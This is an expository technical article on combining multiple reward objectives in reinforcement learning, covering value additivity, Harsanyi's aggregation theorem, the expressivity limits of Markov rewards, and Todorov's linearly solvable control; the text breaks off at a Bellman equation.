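# Algebraic composition of reward objectives in reinforcement learning

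## Rewards, values and what it means to combine objectives

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns to make sequences of decisions. A designer sets the agent's goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Most real tasks involve several aims, but standard learning algorithms need a single number to maximize. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what matters in a drive: progress to the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car.

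Algebraic composition combines several objectives into one using operations with known laws, such as adding or averaging them, taking the smallest or largest, or joining them with AND, OR and NOT. Its main attraction is that an agent that has learned to pursue each objective separately might be able to reuse what it learned to pursue a combination without further training, provided that the operation on the objectives has a corresponding operation on what the agent has learned.

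### Decision processes and value functions

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

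Discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ before adding it to the sum, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 points three steps from now adds 7.29 points to the sum. Discounting keeps the total finite when a process never ends, but it is optional for tasks that are certain to end.

A value function gives the expected total reward. $V^\pi(s)$ is the total that policy $\pi$ collects on average from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A star marks the best achievable version, so $V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under an optimal policy. Optimal values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation, which Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, write as

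$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over possible next states. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from then on. Take a corridor where stepping through the last door pays 10 and every other step pays nothing. The room next to the door has value 10, the room before it 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the one before that 8.1. Learning algorithms apply the rule over and over until the numbers settle, and the agent then picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

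### Three places to combine

Suppose several tasks have the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor and differ only in their rewards. A designer can combine the tasks by combining their rewards, their value functions or their policies.

Merging the rewards creates a new task. Adamczyk and colleagues define composition as a function $F$ that takes the separate rewards for each state and action and returns a single reward, $\tilde r(s,a) = F(r_1(s,a), \dots, r_M(s,a))$. By default, the agent has to solve the new task from scratch.

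To merge value functions, an agent first learns a separate $Q$ for each objective, then combines their values and acts on the result. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two such rules, adding the individual values or taking their minimum over the entities that an agent must avoid. It treats the result as a low-fidelity approximation of the optimal value that takes little computation once the individual value functions have been learned.

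The third place to combine objectives is in the policies. The agent can blend or multiply the action probabilities of several policies, or let the policies vote. However, if one policy votes for left and another for right, the votes don't show which objective stands to lose more.

Applying the same operation to rewards or to values can give different results. Suppose an episode has two steps. The first gives a reward of 1 for objective A and 0 for objective B, and the second gives 0 for A and 1 for B. Taking the minimum of the rewards at each step gives a total of 0, but taking the minimum of the two values, which here are the total rewards for each objective, gives 1. An agent can therefore raise the minimum of the values by serving the objectives in turn, but to raise the minimum of the rewards it must serve both at the same step. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority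 Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) combines values because an action may set one objective back for a while and still serve all of them better in the long run.

This separation raises the field's central question of when an operation on rewards corresponds to an operation on solutions. When it does, the agent can solve a new combined task by arithmetic on its stored solutions. Researchers call this zero-shot composition.

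### Why optimal values do not add

If a reward is a weighted sum $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$, then for any fixed policy $\pi$ the action-value function is the same weighted sum, $Q^\pi = \sum_i w_i Q_i^\pi$. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves this in a few lines, using the fact that discounted sums and expectations are both linear. The proof assumes only that the environment is an MDP.

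Optimal values behave differently. For example, an agent at a fork earns a reward of 10 on the first objective and 0 on the second, written (10, 0), if it goes left, and (0, 10) if it goes right. Either move ends the episode.

- With only the first objective, the agent goes left and gets 10.
- With only the second, it goes right and gets 10.
- With the sum of both, left pays 10 + 0 and right pays 0 + 10, so the best it can get is 10, not 20.

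For any fixed policy, the values of the two objectives add up to the value of the summed task. An agent that tosses a coin at the fork, for example, averages 5 on each objective and 10 on the sum. Optimal values may not add up this way, because each objective can have a different best policy and the agent can only follow one. Therefore $\max_\pi (V_1^\pi + V_2^\pi) \le \max_\pi V_1^\pi + \max_\pi V_2^\pi$, with equality when some single policy is best for both objectives. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that, in general, no simple procedure turns the two optimal value functions into that of the summed task, and that the agent has to solve the Bellman equation again.

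An agent that adds the optimal values anyway can fail badly. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses a fork like this one with a third action, staying put. A separate learner estimates the optimal values for each objective, and the agent picks the action with the largest sum. Left and right each score 10. Staying scores $10\gamma + 10\gamma$, because each learner's value assumes that the agent will pursue that learner's objective next. With $\gamma = 0.9$ that makes 18, so the agent stays. The values are the same at every later step, so it stays forever and never collects a reward. Random tie-breaking does not help, because staying has a strictly higher sum than the other actions. In this example, the agent gets stuck whenever $\gamma$ exceeds one half.

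Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. To fix the problem, they propose that each learner evaluate the policy that the whole system follows, instead of the policy it would follow alone. This restores the additivity that holds for fixed policies, and if all learners see the full state, the method converges to the true optimum of the summed task. However, each learner's values then depend on which other objectives are in the sum, so they can no longer be reused as they are in a different combination.

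The optimal values of the separate tasks still limit the optimal value of the combined task. Adamczyk and colleagues prove one-sided bounds that hold for arbitrary rewards and random transitions. For a sum with non-negative weights, the combined optimal value is at most the weighted sum of the separate ones. For OR, which takes the larger reward at each step, it is at least the larger of the separate optimal values. For AND, which takes the smaller reward, it is at most the smaller of them. How tight these bounds are depends on the task. At the original fork, the optimal value for OR is exactly 10, which equals its lower bound. The optimal value for AND is 0, because neither branch gives reward on both objectives, but its upper bound is 10.

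### The laws an operation can obey

Mathematicians describe operations by the laws they satisfy, and each law has a simple meaning when applied to objectives. In the table, $\circ$ stands for any operation, $\land$ for AND, $\lor$ for OR and $\lnot$ for NOT. The symbol 1 denotes an objective that always holds, and 0 denotes one that never holds.

| Property | Law | What it means for objectives |
|---|---|---|
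| Idempotence | $a \circ a = a$ | Stating an objective twice does not make it count double. |
| Commutativity | $a \circ b = b \circ a$ | The order of the objectives has no effect. |
| Associativity | $(a \circ b) \circ c = a \circ (b \circ c)$ | The grouping of three or more objectives has no effect. |
| Monotonicity | if $b \le c$, then $a \circ b \le a \circ c$ | Doing better on one objective never lowers the combined score. |
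| Absorption | $a \land (a \lor b) = a$ and $a \lor (a \land b) = a$ | "Safe, and also safe or fast" asks for no more than "safe". |
| Distributivity | $a \land (b \lor c) = (a \land b) \lor (a \land c)$, and the same with $\land$ and $\lor$ swapped | "Safe, and fast or cheap" equals "safe and fast, or safe and cheap". |
| Identity elements | $1 \land a = a$ and $0 \lor a = a$ | An objective that always holds drops out of an AND; one that never holds drops out of an OR. |
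| Complements | $a \land \lnot a = 0$ and $a \lor \lnot a = 1$ | No outcome meets both an objective and its negation, and every outcome meets one of them. |

*A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) lists all of these except monotonicity as axioms of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false.

Familiar operations satisfy different properties on the list. Addition is commutative, associative and monotone, but not idempotent, so repeating an objective changes the result. Knox and colleagues warn about a driving reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs. The sum counts damage to the car twice, which gives it more weight than the designer may have intended.

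The average of two scores is idempotent but not associative. Averaging 0 with 4, then the result with 8, gives 5, but averaging 4 with 8 first, then the result with 0, gives 3. A designer who nests averages therefore weights the scores implicitly through the order of nesting. Minimum and maximum satisfy the most laws. On scores from 0 to 1, with $1 - a$ as the negation, they satisfy every law in the table except complements. For example, a score of 0.5 has the negation 0.5, and the minimum of the two is 0.5 instead of 0. If scores can only be 0 or 1, the complement laws hold too.

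### Homomorphisms

A homomorphism is a map that preserves operations, meaning that combining two things and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map to each and then combining the results. For example, the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithms of 100 and 1,000 are 2 and 3, and their sum, 5, is the logarithm of $100 \times 1{,}000$. A map can preserve one operation but not another. Squaring preserves multiplication, since $(3 \times 4)^2 = 9 \times 16$, but not addition, since $(3+4)^2$ is 49 while $9 + 16$ is 25.

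In reinforcement learning, the map from tasks to solutions is a homomorphism if solving a combined task gives the same answer as combining the separate solutions. Evaluating a fixed policy is a homomorphism from adding rewards to adding values. Finding the optimal value is not, and the fork shows that replacing addition with another formula would not fix this. In the original fork, the optimal value is 10 for each objective and 10 for their sum. If left instead gives rewards of (10, 10) and right gives none, the optimal value is still 10 for each objective but 20 for their sum. A formula that uses only the two optimal values of a state would have to return 10 in one case and 20 in the other from the same inputs, so no such formula can be right in both.

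An exact law therefore requires either a different kind of decision problem or a richer kind of solution. Saxe and colleagues use problems in which a soft maximum replaces the hard one, so solutions add after a suitable transformation. Nangue Tasse and colleagues restrict how tasks may differ and have the agent learn the value of reaching every possible goal. With this approach, they prove a homomorphism for AND, OR and NOT.

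### Composition that keeps its meaning

A homomorphism guarantees that the combined solution fits the combined reward. Whether the combined reward expresses what the designer wanted is a separate matter.

Suppose a designer wants a car to be safe AND fast and scores each objective from 0 to 1. A cautious car scores 0.6 for safety and 0.3 for speed. A reckless car crashes, so it scores 0 for safety, but it scores 1 for speed. In a weighted sum with equal weights of one half, the reckless car wins by 0.5 to 0.45 because its speed makes up for the crash. Taking the minimum instead gives the cautious car 0.3 and the reckless car 0, and these scores can still be read as the degree to which each car is both safe and fast. Composition preserves meaning when the combined score can be read as the statement built from its parts.

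Some published reward functions make this kind of trade. In a 2021 survey, Knox and colleagues examined nine reward functions from research on autonomous driving, including one from a paper on a racing game. They compared the total reward each function gave to two trips, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash the higher total. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All of them had started from a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

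It is debatable whether to blame addition or the choice of weights. Knox and colleagues do not blame addition, because they think a correctly weighted fuel cost would hardly ever cause a collision, whose harm would far outweigh the fuel saved. El Mabsout and colleagues consider tuning weights inherently flawed, since the weights obscure the intention behind them. The survey's result supports the narrower claim that designers often choose bad weights. In the example above, a weight of 0.9 on safety puts the cautious car well ahead, at 0.57 to 0.1. Axioms of rational choice also provide a serious defence of weighted sums. But better weights only correct the ranking. A total of 0.57 still does not show whether both objectives were met tolerably or one was met very well and the other failed.

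El Mabsout and colleagues build their alternative on *fulfillment*, a score from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success, and they require that combining fulfillments yields another fulfillment. For this reason, they want AND to be idempotent, meaning that combining an objective with itself leaves its score unchanged. If AND multiplied the scores, an objective fulfilled to 0.5 would drop to 0.25 when stated twice. They give up associativity to get idempotence. Their AND is zero if any objective scores zero.

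That rule applies to long-run expected values, so the formula doesn't fully capture the sentence it stands for. At the original fork, with payoffs rescaled to (1, 0) and (0, 1), an agent that chooses by coin toss has an expected fulfillment of 0.5 on each objective. The minimum is therefore 0.5, even though every run fails one objective completely.

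## Weighted sums and the axioms behind them

Designers usually start with a weighted sum, $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$, for practical reasons. The result is an ordinary reward function, so any standard learning algorithm can maximize it. A fixed policy's value under $R$ is the same weighted sum of its values under each $R_i$, and the designer can adjust the influence of each objective by changing its weight $w_i$.

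The weighted sum's convenience doesn't show that it expresses what the designer wants. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, observes that researchers often combine objectives without a clear justification. There is a justification from economics. If preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, the weighted sum is the only possible rule for combining objectives. Anyone who wants a minimum or a product instead has to reject at least one of those axioms.

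### Preferences over lotteries

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices under uncertainty amount to maximizing the average of some number. The choices are between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write $A \succsim B$ if lottery $A$ is at least as good as lottery $B$, and $pA + (1-p)C$ for the lottery that leads to $A$ with probability $p$ and to $C$ otherwise. There are four axioms:

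- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not.
- **Transitivity:** if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- **Independence:** $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for every $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

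*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the independence axiom with an example. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana. They should then also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The chocolate is the same in both cases, so it should not affect the choice.

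Continuity excludes absolute priorities. If a designer ranks safety above any gain in speed, a safe, fast trip is better than a safe, slow trip, which is better than a crash. A mixture of the safe, fast trip and the crash is then worse than the slow trip if the crash has any probability at all, and better if it has none. This violates continuity, which requires some mixture to be exactly as good as the slow trip.

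Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ over outcomes always gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility. This function is unique except that adding a constant to $u$ or multiplying it by a positive number leaves every choice unchanged.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used these axioms to study how a group's preferences should depend on those of its members. His theorem works equally well with objectives in place of people. In the version that Pitis uses, it has three premises:

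1. Each objective's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms, so it has a utility function $V_i$.
2. The combined ranking satisfies them too, so it has a utility function $V$.
3. If two lotteries are equally good for every objective, they are equally good in the combined ranking. This premise is called Pareto indifference.

It follows that $V = c + \sum_i w_i V_i$ for some constant $c$ and some fixed weights $w_i$.

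A proof sketch for two objectives describes each lottery by its pair of expected utilities $(V_1, V_2)$. By the third premise, two lotteries with the same pair have the same $V$, so $V = f(V_1, V_2)$ for some function $f$. If two lotteries are mixed half and half, the mixture's pair lies midway between the two original pairs, and its $V$ lies midway between the two original values, because all three utilities are expectations. Mixing in other proportions gives the corresponding weighted averages. Therefore $f$ must be straight along every line, and only functions of the form $c + w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$ have this property. The premises exclude the minimum and the product because neither is straight along every line.

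The theorem fixes the form of the combination but not the weights. Each $V_i$ has an arbitrary unit, so a weight has no meaning until someone chooses the unit. Doubling the scale of $V_1$, for example, halves $w_1$. Pareto indifference also permits negative weights. Positive weights require the stronger premise that a lottery which is better for one objective and no worse for the others is better overall. Pitis also points out that the theorem tacitly assumes all the rankings use the same probabilities. It fails if the people behind the objectives disagree about how likely the outcomes are.

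Pareto indifference rules out some reasonable preferences. For example, suppose one fair coin toss leads to either full success on both objectives, (1, 1), or failure on both, (0, 0), and another leads to either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each objective has an expected value of 0.5 under both tosses, so the combined ranking must treat the tosses as equally good. But a designer who wants a car to be both safe and fast has a good reason to prefer the first toss, because it achieves both objectives half of the time and the second never does.

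### Additive and multiplicative utility

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* gives weaker conditions. It describes an outcome by several attributes, such as safety and speed, and derives the form of the overall utility from how preferences about one attribute depend on the others.

Utility independence holds for an attribute if preferences among lotteries over that attribute stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the other attributes. For example, someone's willingness to gamble on travel time should not change with the level of safety. Additive independence is stronger because it requires preferences to depend only on the separate probabilities for each attribute, and not on which levels occur together. Someone whose preferences meet this condition must be indifferent between the two coin tosses above.

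Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be utilities for the two attributes, scaled from 0 to 1. Under additive independence, the overall utility is a weighted sum, $u = k_1u_1 + k_2u_2$. If each attribute is only utility independent of the other, an extra term appears:

$$u = k_1u_1 + k_2u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\,u_1u_2$$

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the utilities of full success on one attribute and complete failure on the other. If they add up to 1, the product term vanishes, leaving the weighted sum. If both are 0.2, the product term has a coefficient of 0.6, and most of the utility comes from succeeding at both. The toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) then has an expected utility of 0.5, and the toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) only 0.2. If both constants are 0.8, the coefficient is −0.6 and the second toss has the higher expected utility, 0.8 compared with 0.5, because one success is nearly as good as two.

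With more attributes, the general form is $1 + ku = \prod_i (1 + k\,k_iu_i)$, where $k$ is a scaling constant. This form requires utility independence for every group of attributes, not just single ones. The multiplicative utility satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but violates Harsanyi's third premise.

### The reward hypothesis

Keeney and Raiffa's utilities apply to finished outcomes, whereas a reinforcement learning agent collects its rewards one step at a time. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If that is right, every sensible combination of objectives has a reward function. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the hypothesis with starting much of the field's research, but points out that accepting it means rejecting goals that are incomparable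 or have no common measure.

Bowling and colleagues set out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The four axioms give each history $h$ a utility $u(h)$. One could then define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the history's utility. These rewards add up to the right total, but calculating them may require remembering the whole history. Standard algorithms instead use a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

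To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Put the same step $t$ in front of two histories $A$ and $B$. The axiom requires the difference in their utilities to change by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends on the step alone:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ for some Markov reward $r$ and some discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The discount may differ from step to step, so the result covers more than the usual constant $\gamma$.

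A product of two totals fails the new axiom. Suppose history $A$ collects (0, 5) on the two objectives and history $B$ collects (0, 0), so both products are 0. If a step that earns (1, 0) is added to the start of each history, the totals become (1, 5) and (1, 0), with products 5 and 0. The difference grows from 0 to 5, and no factor can turn 0 into 5. The minimum fails on the same histories because the difference grows from 0 to 1. In both cases, the value of later rewards on the second objective depends on what the agent has already earned on the first. An agent can still pursue such a utility if the designer adds the running totals to the state, which makes the reward Markov again.

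In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes one expected reward while keeping another at or above a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such objectives can violate both the independence and continuity axioms. Suppose a taxi maximizes fares and must keep its expected energy balance at zero or above. Plan $A$ earns 1 with a balance of 0, and plan $B$ earns 3 with a balance of −1, so only $A$ is allowed. Now mix each plan half and half with a plan $C$ that earns nothing and gains 1 unit of energy. Both mixtures respect the limit, but the one with $B$ earns 1.5 and the one with $A$ earns 0.5. Mixing both plans with $C$ has reversed the preference between them, which violates independence.

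One can read this as a flaw in constrained objectives or as a flaw in the axiom. The theorem shows only that a constraint over expected totals is incompatible with all five axioms together.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to describe a task in a fixed environment with finitely many states: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each way, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express in that environment.

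One simple example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward ranks these four above all others. A smaller case with two states and two actions shows why. Suppose the agent should choose a different action in each state, which makes two policies acceptable. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the policies that repeat the same action are optimal too.

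Each part of this task is easy to express separately. A reward of 1 for every move to the left expresses "always move left", and the same works for the other three directions. But no Markov reward on the original states expresses the four objectives joined with OR. As with the product, memory helps. If the state records the agent's first move, a reward can penalize any deviation from it.

Other failures are less troubling. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, the designer distinguishes between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate them, but Bowling and colleagues argue that such a preference concerns nothing that could happen.

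Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that find a suitable reward function in polynomial time or report that none exists. The algorithms solve a linear program, a system of linear inequalities in which the unknowns are the rewards. In an experiment, they sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of several small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Because the sets were random, the result is weak evidence of how often designers want such tasks, but it shows that the failures aren't confined to a few contrived cases.

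### Which combinations reduce to a single reward

Abel and colleagues' tasks need not involve several objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024) focus on the multi-objective case in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total that policy $\pi$ earns on objective $i$. A rule for combining the objectives uses these numbers to rank all policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces the ranking in the same environment with the same discount factor, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does so too. They describe this as a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem. The result needs a separate proof because the policies in a given environment can produce only some of the lotteries that Harsanyi's theorem assumes.

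The theorem excludes several popular rules, apart from degenerate cases:

- **Maximizing the minimum of the $J_i$** has no equivalent reward unless one objective has the lowest value under every policy.
- **Strict priority**, where the second objective only breaks ties on the first, has none if at least two of the objectives rank policies in ways that are neither trivial, nor identical, nor exactly opposite.
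- **Counting how many objectives reach a threshold** has none if some policies reach a threshold and others miss it.
- **Maximizing one objective subject to a threshold on another** has none if some policies meet the threshold and others don't, unless the two objectives rank policies identically.

The fork from the previous section, with payoffs rescaled to (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right, shows why no Markov reward can express the minimum. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ has expected totals of $p$ and $1-p$, and the smaller of the two rises until $p = 0.5$ and then falls. A Markov reward of $a$ for left and $b$ for right gives the policy a value of $pa + (1-p)b$, which is linear in $p$ and so cannot rise and then fall. The coin toss is optimal only if $a = b$, and then every other policy is optimal too.

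The strength of these results depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. They note that if the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markov reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They defend the stricter standard on the grounds that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

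They prove two related limits, the first of which concerns attitudes to risk. A cautious designer might prefer a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a transformation over all conceivable trajectories; it can only rescale and shift the total. The second limit concerns instructions about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer can encode this instruction as a reward in a known environment by working out which states allow a return, but in general no single reward function encodes it in all environments.

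### A compromise that no weights select

The best-known weakness of weighted sums is that they can fail to select a compromise between objectives, whatever the weights. Suppose an agent must choose one of three deterministic policies, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Only the third achieves something on both objectives. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the policies score $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the agent never chooses the third policy, and changing the weights can only switch it between the first two. The minimum scores the policies 0, 0 and 0.4, and the product scores them 0, 0 and 0.16, so both select the third.

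Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that tossing a fair coin between the first two policies gives expected values of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the compromise on both objectives. Once agents may randomize, the achievable pairs of expected values form a convex set, and every pair that isn't worse than another on both objectives maximizes some weighted sum. But maximizing a weighted sum won't necessarily lead the agent to the coin toss. With equal weights, the first two policies and every random mixture of them score 0.5, so a learning algorithm that returns a deterministic policy will pick one of those two.

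Whether the coin toss really is better depends on when the utility is applied. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two forms. If $G_i$ is the total that a single run earns on objective $i$, and $f$ is the rule that combines the totals, the forms are:

$$\text{outer: } f\big(\mathbb{E}[G_1], \mathbb{E}[G_2]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{inner: } \mathbb{E}\big[f(G_1, G_2)\big]$$

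The outer form is the utility of the expected returns. It averages over runs and then combines. The inner form is the expected utility of the returns, which combines within each run and then averages. For a weighted sum, the two are equal. For the minimum, they can differ a great deal:

| What the agent gets | Weighted sum, equal weights | Minimum of expected returns (outer) | Expected minimum of returns (inner) |
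|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) on every run | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reply about randomizing therefore works only for the outer form. A delivery company that cares about averages over thousands of trips can reasonably accept the first coin toss, but a patient who is treated only once cannot, because every run sacrifices one objective completely.

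The table also shows which of Harsanyi's premises each minimum violates. The outer minimum satisfies Pareto indifference, because it gives the two coin tosses the same score, but it violates independence. The policies (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0, but mixing each half and half with (1, 0) leaves the first at 0 and raises the second to 0.5. The inner minimum satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since it is an expected utility, but it violates Pareto indifference by giving the two tosses different scores. For someone who wants AND to mean that both objectives succeed on the same run, Pareto indifference is the easier premise to give up.

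Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives by the rankings of policies that each can produce. With an arbitrary $f$ and any number of reward functions, the outer form can produce every ranking that the inner form can, and more. For instance, it can require that an event happen with a probability of at least one half without rewarding any higher probability. An expected utility cannot do this, because raising the probability of a good outcome always raises the average. But achieving the outer form's full range may require one reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, which makes 40,000 for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism on their list is both the most expressive and easy to optimize. Several, including Markov rewards and temporal logic (a language for statements about what happens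 over time), can produce rankings that others cannot.

### Objectives with different discount factors

So far, all objectives have shared one discount factor. Suppose instead that objectives A and B have equal weights but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and that at some step the agent must choose between a reward of 0.7 for A and a reward of 1 for B. If the choice is now, the agent prefers B's reward because 1 is greater than 0.7. If the choice is one step away, A's reward is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and B's is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent prefers A's. It therefore plans one step ahead to choose A's reward, but chooses B's when it reaches that step.

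Pitis shows how damaging such reversals can be with an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. At every step, an agent either works, which earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, or plays, which earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Working forever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.00, and playing forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.00. The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow, but tomorrow it faces the same calculation and plays again. Because it chooses the best plan anew at every step, it plays forever and gets 1.00, the lowest of the three values.

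Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids the problem in general. The theorem combines Harsanyi's premises with dynamic consistency, the requirement that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions agree with tomorrow's preferences. It also assumes that the objectives may conflict in any way and that each influences the result. The proof calculates the difference in value today between two possible futures in two ways. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences under each objective, measured from the next step on. If the agent discounts each objective separately and then adds, the difference today is $w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2$. If it adds first and then applies the combined discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$, the difference is $\gamma_\Sigma(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2)$. The two must agree for all pairs of futures, including those that differ on only one objective,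 which requires $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \gamma_\Sigma$.

Therefore, when objectives can have different discount factors, no rule that satisfies these axioms can always combine their Markov rewards into a single Markov reward on the same states. The combined reward has to depend on the past, even though none of the individual rewards do. If the discount factors are equal, a weighted sum works. Pitis notes that earlier work on merging decision processes, including the multi-advisor method of Laroche and colleagues, assumed equal discount factors without justification.

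The solution is to let the weights change over time. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. In the example with A and B, the weights after one step are 0.9 and 0.5. A's reward of 0.7 then counts for 0.63 and B's reward of 1 counts for 0.5, so the agent keeps to its plan. The combined reward is Markov again once the state includes the current weights, which adds only one number per objective.

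Under dynamic consistency, the weight of B, the less patient objective, falls to about 0.3% of A's after ten steps. The agent practically ignores B from then on because of preferences it held at the start. Pitis considers this a strong argument against enforcing dynamic consistency over long periods, and proposes "historical discounting", which pulls the weights part of the way back to their starting values at every step. The agent then deviates slightly from its original plan, but B keeps some influence. The designer has to decide how far to pull the weights back, which is a value judgement the axioms don't settle.

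## Linearly solvable control: the first exact composition law

Optimal values generally don't add, but Emanuel Todorov described a class of decision problems in which transformed optimal values do. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) showed that an agent in such a problem can solve certain new tasks exactly by adding up solutions it already has.

Todorov writes about costs to minimize instead of rewards to maximize. A cost is simply a negative reward.

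### Paying to steer

In Todorov's problems, the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next states, whereas in an ordinary MDP it picks an action, such as "left", that determines them. Each problem has passive dynamics $p(x'|x)$, the probabilities that the system would move from state $x$ to state $x'$ if the agent did nothing. In a maze, the passive dynamics might be a random walk. The agent may replace $p$ with any distribution $u(x'|x)$ that gives no probability to transitions that are impossible under $p$, so it cannot jump straight to the goal.

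Each step has a cost with two parts:

$$q(x) + \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = \sum_{x'} u(x'|x)\log\frac{u(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)}$$

The state cost $q(x)$ measures how undesirable state $x$ is. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalizes steering. It is zero if the agent follows the passive dynamics $p$ and grows as $u$ moves away from $p$.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive coin is fair. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Forcing it to land on tails avoids the state cost but adds a steering cost of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The best choice is to bias the coin so that heads comes up with probability about 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38. Optimal behaviour in these problems is therefore usually random.

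### How the equation becomes linear

Let $v(x)$ be the optimal cost-to-go, the expected total cost from state $x$ under the best policy. It obeys a Bellman equation:

$$v(x) = q(x) + \min_u \sum_{x'} u(x'|x)\left[\log\frac{u(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)} + v(x')\right]$$

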